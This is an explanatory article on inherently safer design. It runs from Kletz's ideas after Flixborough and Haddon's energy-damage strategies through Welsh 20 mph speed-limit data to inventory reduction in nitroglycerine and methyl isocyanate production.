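# Inherently safer design and energy limitation in process and electrical safety

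## Hazard, energy and limits that hold whatever fails

Inherently safer design removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment and procedures to control it. It took shape in the chemical industry in the 1970s, and its standard example is a plant that holds so little toxic or flammable material that a leak of all of it would do little damage. Electrical engineers had developed a related idea, intrinsic safety, for coal mines decades earlier. It keeps the energy in a circuit too low for sparks or hot surfaces to ignite the surrounding gas. Both approaches use the design itself to cap a physical quantity, such as the tonnes of solvent in a plant or the joules in a spark. A cap is attractive because it may hold even when something breaks in a way that nobody predicted.

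### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean a physical or chemical property, or a store of energy, that can cause harm. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives as examples the spinning blade of a lawn mower, a cylinder of highly compressed air, petrol, and the toxicity of chlorine. None of these is an event, and none has a probability. Chlorine is as toxic in a sound cylinder as in a leaking one, and reducing such a hazard requires changing the material or the conditions of its use.

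The glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines risk as a measure of injury, damage or loss that combines the likelihood of an incident with its magnitude. In the simplified version, risk is frequency multiplied by consequence.

A staircase shows the difference between hazard and risk. A 70-kilogram person at the top of a 2.6-metre flight has about 1,800 joules of potential energy relative to the floor below, and that energy is the hazard. Suppose someone in the house falls once every four years and one fall in fifty breaks a bone. The risk is then one broken bone in 200 years. A handrail that halves the number of falls halves the risk, and a thick mat at the bottom might make the falls less harmful. Both are safeguards, a word for anything placed between a source of energy and what it could harm, and they leave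 the height, and therefore the hazard, unchanged.

In January 1977, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), used the same example in ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.95* and proposed buying a bungalow as the remedy.

### Two ways to argue that a design is safe

Kletz wrote in that newsletter that the usual way to make a plant safe is to design it, "try to think of all the hazards" and then add equipment to control them. A plant full of flammable gas gets gas detectors, emergency valves, water curtains, fire insulation and fire-fighting gear. The argument for its safety is then a list of the things that can go wrong and what deals with each one.

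Engineers use formal methods to draw up the list. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "none" to each process parameter across the plant. A student exercise from the University of Michigan (2021) does this for a reactor's temperature, pressure, level and composition. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to the preface of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Nomenclature for hazard and risk assessment*, much of the work on such methods came after the industry realised in the early 1970s that it could no longer learn by its mistakes, because the newer plants held too much material.

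A checklist can fail because it leaves out a hazard. CCPS's *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004) describes a plant in Ringwood, Illinois, that ran for more than 40 years without incident. In 2000, water contamination and a failed pressure controller together set off a decomposition reaction that burst a pipe. Nobody was hurt, but the plant's long operating record had not revealed the danger of that combination. The checklist acknowledges that it "will be incomplete".

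The safeguards on the list can also fail. Kletz's newsletter describes an explosion at another company's plant, which mixed oxygen with a hydrocarbon. An automatic trip cut off the oxygen if its concentration rose too high. Staff tested the trip every day, and because the test took over an hour, the trip was out of action for about one-twentieth of the time. One day the oxygen concentration rose during the test, and the explosion injured ten people and did about £2 million of damage. Kletz pointed out that duplicate trips would have helped, but the handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* notes that however reliable each system is, there is still some chance that all of them will fail at once. Kletz later wrote in NEI Magazine that automation doesn't remove the dependence on people but shifts it from the operator to those who design, install, test and maintain the equipment,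 who also make errors.

The other way of arguing is to ask how much harm the plant could do if everything went wrong, and to show that this amount is tolerable. Kletz's version, in the same article, is to reduce the quantity of hazardous material until a leak of the entire contents hardly matters. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a review of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, gives a fuller statement of the argument. Any safeguard can make the worst release less likely, but inherently safer design can also place "an absolute upper bound" on its size. This bound is calculated by assuming that the whole inventory (all the hazardous material present at one time) escapes in the worst weather. It is the same whether the cause is corrosion, a careless forklift driver or a saboteur, so the engineer doesn't need to analyze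 each cause separately.

### One reactor, four kinds of measure

Safety engineers commonly sort their measures into four categories, which are inherent, passive, active and procedural. A single chemical reactor can illustrate all four. In this example, two liquids react and give off heat in a closed, stirred vessel while cold water runs through a jacket around it.

The danger is that the cooling stops. The result can be sudden because, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the heat a reaction produces can rise exponentially with temperature, while the heat the jacket removes rises only linearly. Past a certain point the reaction produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it, which engineers call a runaway. The danger is greater in larger vessels because, as CCPS notes, heat production grows with the cube of a vessel's width and the cooling surface only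 with the square, so a large reactor loses practically no heat over the few minutes of a runaway.

The same checklist therefore tells designers to calculate how hot the mixture would get with no cooling and every molecule reacted:

$$T_{max} = T_0 + \frac{Q}{mc}$$

Here $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $Q$ the total heat of reaction, $m$ the mass of the mixture and $c$ its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For example, a tonne of mixture at 60°C, with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree and 300 megajoules of reaction heat, would warm by 150 degrees to 210°C. If the mixture boils at 110°C, pressure will build in a closed vessel.

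An inherent measure changes the process so that less energy is available to be released. The operators charge only one liquid at the start and feed in the other slowly, at a temperature where it reacts almost as soon as it arrives. If no more than 5 per cent of the second liquid is ever unreacted, and the feed stops when cooling fails, the mixture can heat up by only about 7.5 degrees.

A passive measure leaves the energy in place and controls it with a feature that has no moving parts or sensors. Hendershot gives the example of a runaway reaction that can reach 120 pounds per square inch (about 8 bar) inside a vessel built to withstand 200.

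Active measures have to detect trouble and respond. Hendershot's workshop slides, *Inherently Safer Design* (2008), list several for a reactor that has lost its cooling: a second coolant supply that starts when the flow drops or the temperature rises, a valve that shuts off the feed automatically, and an emergency relief device. Procedural measures depend on people. For example, an operator watches the thermometer and, when the reading passes a set figure, opens a valve at the bottom of the reactor to drop the batch into a tank of quenching liquid.

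According to Hendershot, reliability "usually (but not always)" decreases in that order, from inherent to procedural. Real plants need most or all of the four.

The categories also lack clear boundaries. In an introduction to the subject for the magazine Chemical Engineering Progress (CEP, 2012), Hendershot describes them as regions of a spectrum and gives the strong reactor vessel as a disputed case. Some engineers call it inherently safer because no runaway reaction can burst it, while others call it passive because the pressure still occurs and only the steel contains it. Hendershot argues that the label does not matter if the design is appropriate.

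That is surely right for someone building a plant, but the distinction matters more to anyone asking what a design can guarantee. Passive devices "work because they exist", as the 2008 slides put it, but they can deteriorate, and events can overwhelm them. A dike around a storage tank may crack, or may already be full of rainwater when the tank leaks. Kletz makes the same point in *Inherently Safer Plants* about fire insulation, which can fall off, or which a maintenance crew can remove and forget to put back. Neglect of this sort cannot add energy that was never in the vessel. The slow feed is inherently safer only in that little of the second liquid is waiting in the reactor at any time. The rest is still in a tank at the other end of the pipe, and stopping it takes a valve or a person, which is an active or procedural safeguard.

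### Store, trigger and path

A second, independent way to sort safety measures is by the stage of an accident at which they impose a limit. Most of the accidents discussed here require a store of energy or poison, a trigger that releases it, and a path by which it reaches a victim. In the staircase example, these are the height, the missed step and the fall to a hard floor. A trigger, as the term is used here, is small compared with what it sets off. In a gas explosion, for example, almost all the energy comes from the gas rather than the spark.

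A case in the 2008 slides illustrates all three. A plant conveys a fine plastic powder that a spark can ignite in air, and the explosion can reach about 120 pounds per square inch in a closed space. The engineers could remove the store by handling the plastic as pellets, which are too coarse to form an explosive cloud. They could act on the trigger by earthing the equipment and keeping stray metal out. Or they could block the explosion's path to anyone outside by building the ducts to withstand more than 120 pounds per square inch.

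In its main forms, inherently safer design limits the amount of hazardous material or energy present. Containment, such as a thick reactor wall or the flameproof enclosures around electrical switches in mines, limits how far a release or explosion can spread. Intrinsic safety limits the electrical energy that could cause ignition. *Flameproof Information*, a guide covering British telephone apparatus for explosive atmospheres, distinguishes flameproofing, which restricts the spread of flame, from intrinsic safety, which aims to prevent ignition.

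Limiting the amount of hazardous material supports a broader safety claim than limiting the energy of a possible ignition source. If a vessel holds only a kilogram of solvent, no ignition source can burn more than a kilogram. An intrinsically safe telephone in a gas-filled tunnel leaves the gas as explosive as before, and a miner's match will still ignite it. Engineers can claim only that the telephone will not be the cause. This narrower claim is often the only one available, because nobody can choose how much gas a coal seam gives off.

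### Why the two names are so alike

The electrical term is decades older. Hutcheon (1982), in *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)*, traces the technique to signalling circuits in British mines after the 1913 pit disaster at Senghenydd in Wales. The first certificate for use above ground followed in 1936, and the first formal standard was BSI's *Intrinsically safe electrical apparatus and circuits* (1945).

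Kletz arrived at the term "intrinsically safe" independently of its electrical meaning. After the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people, chemical engineers began to ask why plants held so much flammable liquid. In October 1976 ICI held a seminar on "intrinsically safer" plants, and three months later Kletz used his newsletter to contrast "intrinsically safe" design with "extrinsically safe" design, which relies on added equipment. According to a note since added to the newsletter, the term was changed to "inherently safer" to avoid confusion with intrinsically safe electrical equipment.

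Electrical engineers certify a circuit as intrinsically *safe* against a standard, whereas chemical engineers, according to AIChE (2014), prefer inherently *safer*, so as not to suggest that all risk has gone. A process is also safer only with respect to a named hazard. Replacing a toxic, flammable solvent with carbon dioxide under pressure makes a process inherently safer with respect to fire and poisoning, but introduces a high-pressure hazard.

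### What a limit still takes for granted

AIChE also gives the strongest definition of the ideal, a system "physically incapable of causing harm" regardless of staff mistakes, natural disasters or terrorism. Any real limit raises the question of how much engineers must still know about hazards and faults for it to hold.

A designer can calculate the highest temperature the reactor could reach without knowing why the cooling might stop. But the result is only as accurate as the value of $Q$, and CCPS wants that value for every reaction that could occur in the mixture, including unintended ones. It also wants to know what air, water, rust or a double charge of one ingredient would do. In one of its examples, staff knew that an oxidation reactor contained solids but not what they were. The solids ignited on contact with air and caused a fire. A cap on the inventory of known materials would not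 have covered them.

Slow feeding limits the temperature rise only if the second liquid reacts as it arrives. If the vessel runs cold, at 40°C, so that half of the second liquid accumulates unreacted, the possible rise is 75 degrees instead of the 7.5 in the earlier example. The mixture would reach 115°C, above its boiling point. *Limiting Reactive Feeds By Inherently Safe Design Methodology* deals with a related problem by sizing the feed system so that even its greatest flow, under the worst failure, cannot push the reactor past a safe temperature. The method begins with a rigorous screening of the reactive hazards, which is needed to determine that temperature.

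Regulators' codes reflect the same dependence. *Applying ASME Section VIII UG-140 (Code Case 2211-1) Reasoning* (2026) explains that the American pressure-vessel code lets a plant do without a relief valve if the system's design already prevents excess pressure, but only after people from several disciplines have analysed it in detail. They must still consider possible failures, but they do so once, in advance, to judge whether any could defeat the limit.

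Electrical safety relies more openly on a list of foreseen failures. A circuit must stay too weak to ignite the gas both in normal use and when parts of it fail, and a failed part can let in energy from the mains. *Flameproof Information* therefore requires the protection to last through such short circuits and breaks "as can be foreseen".

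## Harm as energy transfer and Haddon's ten strategies

The staircase, the runaway reactor and the gas-filled mine all fit one general account of injury, in which a body is harmed when energy reaches it in larger amounts, or faster, than its tissues can bear. If this account is right, accidents that start in many different ways can injure people in only a few. The American physician William Haddon based ten strategies for reducing damage on this idea, and inherently safer design corresponds roughly to the first two.

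### From survivors of falls to a theory of injury

Hugh De Haven, an American inventor, was the only survivor of a mid-air collision between two training aircraft in 1917. Most people then attributed such survivals to luck. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, describes how De Haven later dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, then collected newspaper cuttings about eight people who had fallen much further and calculated the forces on each.

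In 1942, De Haven published a paper on survivors of falls from 50 to 150 feet (15 to 46 metres). Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), credits De Haven with showing that the outcome of an impact depends on what the body hits and how much force it can withstand, as well as on speed. The body proved able to withstand a great deal of force. Haddon concluded that most people who died in vehicle crashes could have lived if manufacturers had packaged them better. A later study, summarised in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, examined 137 people who had survived falls of up to 275 feet (84 metres). The researchers picked them from about 12,000 recorded falls, so the cases show the extremes a body can survive rather than the usual outcome.

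Baker and Haddon (1974) report in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* that the American officer John Paul Stapp, properly restrained, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. His average deceleration was about 21 times gravity. An unbelted driver who hits the dashboard at 50 km/h and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at nearly 200 times gravity. If both weigh 70 kilograms, Stapp's body lost about 400 times as much energy as the driver's, under roughly a tenth of the force. An account of harm as energy transfer therefore has to include the rate of transfer as well as the amount. A cap on the amount alone can be stricter than safety requires, since a larger amount may do no harm if it is transferred slowly.

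De Haven had worked on falls and crashes, and others looked for what all injuries have in common. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon proposed studying injuries like infectious diseases, and compared the germ to a loose board that trips someone. Haddon thought this was a mistake, because malaria requires the parasite but many falls happen without a loose board. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson suggested a better common cause, writing that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." He listed five forms of energy: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical.

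Haddon reached much the same view three months later, without having read Gibson's paper, and developed it in two ways from 1963. First, he distinguished the energy from whatever carries it. A hot rivet carries heat and a power line carries electricity, much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite, and many safety measures act on the carrier. Second, he included substances, such as carbon monoxide, that injure people by interfering with the body's own exchange of energy. The three-block model in the electronics standard IEC 62368-1 similarly consists of an energy source, a safeguard and a body.

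### Ten strategies on one staircase

Haddon published a first list in 1970 in "On the Escape of Tigers". *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (Haddon, 1973) gave the version that later writers usually cite. One of its case studies concerned broken thigh bones among the elderly, so the 2.6-metre staircase described earlier, now with an elderly resident, is a fair test of the list. The table paraphrases the 1980 wording, which replaced "energy" with "hazard".

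| Strategy | On the staircase | What it limits | Works without knowing why the person fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Build a bungalow | Amount | Yes |
| 2. Reduce the amount of the hazard | Break the flight with a turn and a landing halfway, so that the longest fall is 1.3 metres | Amount | Yes |
| 3. Prevent its release | Non-slip treads, a handrail, better light | Release | No |
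| 4. Modify the rate or spread of its release | Make the stairs less steep, so that a person slides instead of dropping | Release | Yes |
| 5. Separate hazard and person in time or space | Move the bedroom downstairs | Path | Yes |
| 6. Put a material barrier between them | Padding worn over the hips | Path | Yes |
| 7. Modify basic qualities of the hazard | Round off the edges of the steps | Path | Yes |
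| 8. Make the person more resistant | Treat osteoporosis | None of these; it raises the threshold of injury | Yes |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | A pendant alarm that calls an ambulance | Nothing; it reduces the consequences | Yes |
| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Surgery and physiotherapy | Nothing; it repairs | Yes |

The strategies overlap. Padding on the floor, for example, could count as a barrier or as a change in the quality of the hazard. Haddon offered the list as an aid to thinking and gave no formula for choosing among the ten. The first strategy is perhaps the most useful, because people tend to skip it. Haddon worded it in 1973 as preventing the "marshalling" of energy, meaning its collection in a form that can do harm. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, argue that this strategy makes designers ask whether a dangerous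 product needs to exist, and give all-terrain vehicles as an example.

Only the third strategy depends on a theory of how accidents start; non-slip treads, for example, don't prevent a fall caused by fainting. The others can work, in Haddon's words, "without exhaustive knowledge of their exact causes". Pasteurising milk protects people even if nobody knows which microbes were in it, and evacuating the streets around a burning chemical plant protects residents from smoke of unknown composition.

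That is a weaker property than remaining effective no matter what fails. The half-landing needs nothing further to work, but hip padding helps only if the person wears it, and the pendant needs a working battery.

Haddon's partial remedy was to prefer measures that require no action from the people they protect. He called these "passive", using the word more broadly than chemical engineers do. He counted an airbag as passive because the driver does nothing, whereas a chemical engineer would call it active because it has to sense the crash and respond. Baker and Haddon's article gives some evidence for the preference. Researchers showed television messages promoting seat belts to viewers on one of two cable networks in the same community, and belt use did not rise. Belt use was higher in cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants had gone through a sequence involving the belts,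 but still only about half the drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars. Baker and Haddon argued that an airbag or a good guardrail can save lives whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road.

### Where the energy account strains

Drowning fits the theory poorly because no damaging energy reaches the body. Instead, water keeps out the oxygen that the body needs for its metabolism. Haddon treated water as an agent that interferes with energy exchange. Similarly, the definition of injury in *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* covers a lack of "vital elements", such as oxygen, as well as exposure to energy. Frostbite fits even less well, since it comes from too little heat. Haddon called the missing heat a "negative agent", by analogy with the missing vitamin in scurvy.

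These additions keep the classification workable, but energy caps don't address all the harms they cover. For burns, less heat is safer and none is safest, but preventing frostbite means keeping the body above a minimum by continuing to supply or conserve heat. A design that limits the energy present does not prevent harm caused by having too little. Similarly, limiting a diver's air supply does not protect the diver from running out of air.

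Limiting the quantity of a hazard also works for poisons, though the relevant quantity is mass, not energy. A fatal dose of cyanide is measured in grams, and a plant or a tin of paint can be made to hold less of a poison. Limiting the initial quantity is less useful for microbes because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could have about a billion descendants after ten hours, given enough food, so a small starting amount puts no useful upper limit on the final one. Controlling bacteria therefore requires removing every one, keeping them contained, or denying them the conditions for growth.

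One of Haddon's 1973 case studies dealt with mob damage to the White House, and by 1980 he claimed that the ten strategies covered every measure against any environmental hazard, including whalers and governments that wage war. A mob does its damage with mechanical energy and fire, so several strategies apply easily, such as keeping the crowd small, keeping it at a distance, and putting up a fence. But unlike heat, a crowd that meets a fence may look for another way in. Measures that block a path therefore lose much of their value against people who can choose another, while limits on how many people come, or what they bring, lose less.

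The wider claim also gives engineers less guidance on what to measure than a theory about energy did. A list that applies equally to asbestos, whalers and falling down the stairs is still a good prompt for ideas, but the hazards it covers have no common unit, so someone has to find a quantity to limit in each case.

Nancy Leveson, an American researcher on software safety, objected in *Safeware* (1995) that energy models leave out losses in which no energy is released. A program that deletes a hospital's records, or steers a space probe away from its target, may cause a serious loss without burning or striking anyone. The model can be defended by limiting it to bodily injury, which is what Haddon and Gibson were explaining. Software can crush or irradiate a body only through a machine that delivers the energy. If a radiotherapy machine's beam were too weak to burn, no software error could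 make it burn a patient, though it would also be of little use against a tumour. This defence seems sound for physical injury, but Leveson's objection still holds for losses of money, a mission or information, where the model gives designers no energy to limit.

### Speed limits as caps on energy

Roads are the most familiar place where a public authority tries to limit energy itself. The kinetic energy of a car of mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

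$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 1,500-kilogram car has about 52 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second). At 50 km/h it has about 145 kilojoules, or 2.8 times as much for a speed only 1.7 times as high. Most of this energy stays with the car when it hits a pedestrian, but a 70-kilogram person thrown forward at the car's speed gains about 2.4 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 6.8 at 50 km/h, which is the same ratio.

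The square law also affects braking. Suppose two identical cars, one at 30 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, start braking side by side and equally hard. Over any given distance, the brakes remove the same amount of energy from each car. Since $50^2 - 30^2 = 40^2$, the faster car is still doing 40 km/h at the point where the slower one stops, and it would probably badly injure a child standing just beyond that point.

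Risk appears to rise even faster than energy. Davis, in *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety*, puts a pedestrian's risk at less than 10 per cent when the car is travelling below 30 km/h and about 50 per cent at 45 km/h, where the energy is only 2.25 times as high as at 30 km/h. Such a steep rise would be expected if bodies have a threshold. The figures need care, however. They come from a 2008 road safety manual, and Davis describes them as risks of "bodily injury", although a figure below 10 per cent makes more sense for death. Risks calculated from police records also tend to be too high, because the records often omit collisions that hurt nobody. The Welsh Government's *Police recorded road collisions and casualties*, for instance, excludes them.

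Wales has run the largest recent British trial. On 17 September 2023 it lowered the default limit on most 30 mph roads to 20 mph (from 48 to 32 km/h). A car travelling at exactly the new limit has 56 per cent less kinetic energy than one travelling at exactly the old limit. According to the Welsh Government's press release *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* (29 October 2026), collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads were 37 per cent lower in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2023, and casualties were 35 per cent lower. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, gives provisional counts of 299 collisions, down from 477, and 378 casualties, down from 584. Statisticians combine the two kinds of road because the length of 20 mph road grew from about 870 to 13,000 kilometres, and almost all of the increase came from 30 mph roads.

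A comparison of two springs can't show how much of this the limit caused. Collisions on these roads had been declining for a decade, according to an earlier Welsh Government release. Nearly half of the drop since 2023 came between spring 2025 and spring 2026, when collisions on these roads fell by 22 per cent, although the new limit was in force throughout that year. Drivers may have been slow to adapt, but collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 19 per cent in the same year, so something else probably contributed too.

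Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) offers a better test because it compares Wales with its neighbours. It uses four-quarter averages to smooth out seasonal variation and covers the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024.

| Change in recorded collisions | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
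| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

Neither a general British trend nor a general Welsh one would produce this pattern. The effect on severe harm is less certain. The number of people killed or seriously injured on the Welsh 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11.0 per cent, or by 17.4 per cent after adjusting for how police classify injuries. Dyfed-Powys Police switched in 2023 to a system that records more injuries as serious, and Peters (2026), in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*, notes that statisticians have since queried injury records from South Wales Police. Transport for Wales, which monitors the policy, wants at least three years of collision data, and the final evaluation is due in 2029.

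Price (2026), in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures*, reports that 91 people died on Welsh roads in 2025, seven more than in 2024, and that campaigners accused Reform UK politicians of wrongly blaming the 20 mph limit. The increase is very weak evidence for or against the limit, because the total covers roads of every speed and chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven in counts this small.

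Studies elsewhere in the United Kingdom show a more basic weakness, which is that drivers can ignore the sign. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* measured traffic on 66 streets and found that the mean speed had fallen by 1.34 mph, or 5.7 per cent, a year after the change. By the square law, a car travelling at the new mean speed had about 11 per cent less kinetic energy. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* compared the affected streets in Belfast with control sites over three years and found little change in mean speed and no statistically significant difference in collisions.

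A posted speed limit is therefore a procedural safeguard, even though it addresses energy. It protects a pedestrian who steps out without looking only if the driver obeys it, and the drivers who ignore it carry the most energy. Baker and Haddon's example of reducing the amount of energy was instead to lower the speed that cars can reach. A car that could not exceed 20 mph on a level street would stay within that limit however its driver behaved.

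## The four principles of inherently safer chemical plants

A chemical plant that holds too little hazardous material to do much harm is like a car that cannot exceed 20 mph. Some chemical engineers had always tried to avoid hazards instead of controlling them, but according to Kletz nobody studied the idea systematically until after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire. The studies that followed led to four principles: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Minimising and substituting limit how bad an accident can be, as does much of moderating. Simplifying mainly makes an accident less likely.

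### Flixborough and the question Kletz asked

The Nypro works at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon. In one step, air reacted with hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, in a chain of six reactors. When one reactor cracked in March 1974, staff removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the Court of Inquiry, found that the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody had calculated whether the flexible joints at its ends could withstand the forces on them.

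On Saturday 1 June the pipe assembly gave way. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

Estimates of the leak vary widely. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives 10 to 15 tonnes, CCPS's *Flixborough Case History* (2005) and IChemE give 30, and ARIA, the French government's accident database, gives 40 to 60. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material, well above all of these estimates.

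The plant held so much cyclohexane because the process was inefficient. Only 6 per cent reacted on each pass through the reactors. The plant distilled off the rest, which Kletz described as getting "free rides", and recycled it. To convert one tonne, the plant had to pass nearly 17 tonnes through the reactors at 155°C and under pressure.

The Court blamed the temporary pipe. It found that the plant as first designed posed no unacceptable risk, and it recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original equipment. Kletz was more interested in why so much cyclohexane had been there to leak. In a lecture at Widnes on 14 December 1977, published the following May as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants really needed so much hazardous material, whether safer materials would do, and whether high temperatures and pressures were necessary.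 As CEP quotes him, he did not want to ban large inventories, and he thought good design and operation could control them where they were essential. But he complained that designers had given their size no conscious thought.

The two diagnoses are compatible. The Court itself suggested that money might often be better spent "on making the original plant safer" than on elaborate safety systems. But rules on modifications can prevent another badly designed pipe if people follow them, while a smaller inventory limits the damage from a leak, whatever its cause, without making the leak less likely.

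### The principles and their older names

Kletz used other terms at first, and both sets are still in use. The table matches them, with definitions that paraphrase CEP's.

| Principle | Kletz's earlier term | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Intensification | Uses less of the hazardous material, or smaller equipment |
| Substitute | Substitution | Uses a less hazardous material or reaction |
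| Moderate | Attenuation, and most of "limitation of effects" | Uses the material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions |
| Simplify | Elimination of hazardous equipment or operations | Removes unnecessary complexity |

Kletz used "limiting effects" to mean changing the reaction conditions or limiting the energy available, without adding protective equipment. Later writers have broadened the category. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) counts blast walls as moderation, as well as a refinery's decision to move its control building to a remote site. Both measures can save lives, as the deaths in the Flixborough control room suggest, but Hendershot prefers to classify containment as passive.

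### Minimise: making nitroglycerine in two minutes

In a process that runs continuously, the amount of material inside at any moment is the rate of flow multiplied by the time each portion spends there:

$$M = F \times t$$

A designer can therefore shrink the inventory without reducing output by making the process faster.

Nitroglycerine is the standard example. Manufacturers make it by adding glycerine to a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids. Chemistry World's *Continuous production with microreactors* explains that the reaction gives off so much heat that it can run away above about 30°C, so in the traditional method workers add the glycerine drop by drop and cool the mixture continually. According to Rogers and Hallam, in *A Chemical Approach to Inherent Safety*, each batch contained about a tonne and took two hours. An operator watched the temperature from a one-legged stool, which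 made it hard to doze off. If the control system failed, the explosion usually destroyed the whole plant.

In the modern process, a jet of acid creates a vacuum that sucks in the glycerine and mixes the two almost at once. The material spends only two minutes in the reactor, so at a tonne every two hours the reactor holds about 17 kilograms, a sixtieth of the old batch. *Plant Design for Safety* (2022) reports a thousandfold reduction in the severity of an explosion, far more than the shorter time alone would explain. The jet also regulates the mixture without any sensor or controller that could fail. If the acid slows down, the suction weakens and less glycerine enters.

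Hendershot describes a similar change to another nitration process, from a batch reactor of about 6,000 US gallons (23,000 litres) to a continuous one of about 100 gallons (380 litres). The designers first asked what limited the reaction's speed. The acid had to mix into the liquid and then pass from watery droplets into the oily material where it reacted, and the heat had to escape. Vigorous mixing, smaller droplets and more cooling surface sped up all these steps. The batch reactor had needed much of its volume only because its mixing was slow.

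### What a tenfold cut does to a blast

A blast wave spreads its energy through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. As a result, the distance $R$ at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the exploding mass $W$:

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \left(\frac{W_2}{W_1}\right)^{1/3}$$

For a tenfold cut, the ratio is $0.1^{1/3}$, or 0.46, so the distance falls by slightly more than half. The area within that distance falls by 78 per cent, as does the number of people exposed if they are spread evenly.

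The explosion at Flixborough damaged 644 of the 756 houses in Burton-upon-Stather, about two miles (3.2 kilometres) away. An explosion a tenth as large would have produced the same pressures at about 1.5 kilometres. That reduction might not have saved the control room, which stood right beside the reactors. Protecting people that close requires a much larger reduction, because even an explosion a thousandth as large produces the same pressures at a tenth of the distance.

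The cube root also reduces the effect of uncertainty about quantities. The highest estimate of the Flixborough leak is six times the lowest, but if the blast energy was proportional to the size of the leak, the damage distances would differ by a factor of only 1.8.

That proportion is itself an assumption. Burning 30 tonnes of cyclohexane releases about as much energy as 310 tonnes of TNT, so if that much leaked, only between a twentieth and a seventh of the energy went into the blast. The share varies with how well the vapour mixes with air and how much equipment it flows around. The law is reasonable for comparing two similar explosions, but it can't be used to predict how a particular cloud will explode.

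### Substitute: three ways to make a pesticide

Ten years after Flixborough, a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) leaked at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that boils at about 39°C. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014) describes how water got into the tank while the plant was shut down and reacted with the MIC. The heat from the reaction boiled the rest out through a relief valve. The scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was not running, and workers had removed a corroded pipe that led to the flare. The release killed at least 3,000 people and left more than 100,000 with permanent injuries.

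MIC was an intermediate, a substance that a plant makes only to turn into something else. Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. The plant used it to make carbaryl, an insecticide that manufacturers could also make without MIC.

Union Carbide, Bhopal's parent company, used both routes at Institute, West Virginia, the site of its main MIC plant, according to the National Research Council. From 1961 to 1977 Institute made carbaryl by the chloroformate route, in which 1-naphthol reacts with phosgene and the product then reacts with methylamine. In 1978 the company switched to combining the phosgene and methylamine first, which makes MIC, and then adding the 1-naphthol. Both routes use the same ingredients, but the older one does not produce MIC. The company said it switched because the older route was corrosive, produced a lot of waste and had a lower yield, 86 per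 cent against 92.

The chloroformate route involves no MIC, so a faulty valve or scrubber cannot release any. Both routes still need phosgene, which is also very toxic.

Another option is to make MIC but not store it. After Bhopal, DuPont could no longer get MIC from Institute, and in 1985 it developed a process that makes MIC as a hot gas and feeds it almost immediately into the next reaction. DuPont had little choice but to use the gas quickly, because the process also produces water, which reacts with MIC. Edwards describes what seems to be the same plant, and reports that it never holds more than a few pounds of MIC, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount in the Bhopal tank. Edwards says the gas reacts with 1-naphthol, which would make carbaryl, but the National Research Council lists the products as two related pesticides, methomyl and oxamyl. A later owner of Institute considered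 DuPont's method, but would first have had to find out whether its pesticide units could run on MIC gas.

The Institute plant, meanwhile, continued to store MIC. By 2008 it kept up to 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes), enough for about ten days of normal production. In the 1990s its owner calculated the effects of releasing all 253,600 pounds (115 tonnes) from an underground tank. Concentrations above 5 parts per million, which can threaten life within an hour, would reach 9 miles (14 kilometres), and those above 0.5 parts per million would reach 28 miles (45 kilometres).

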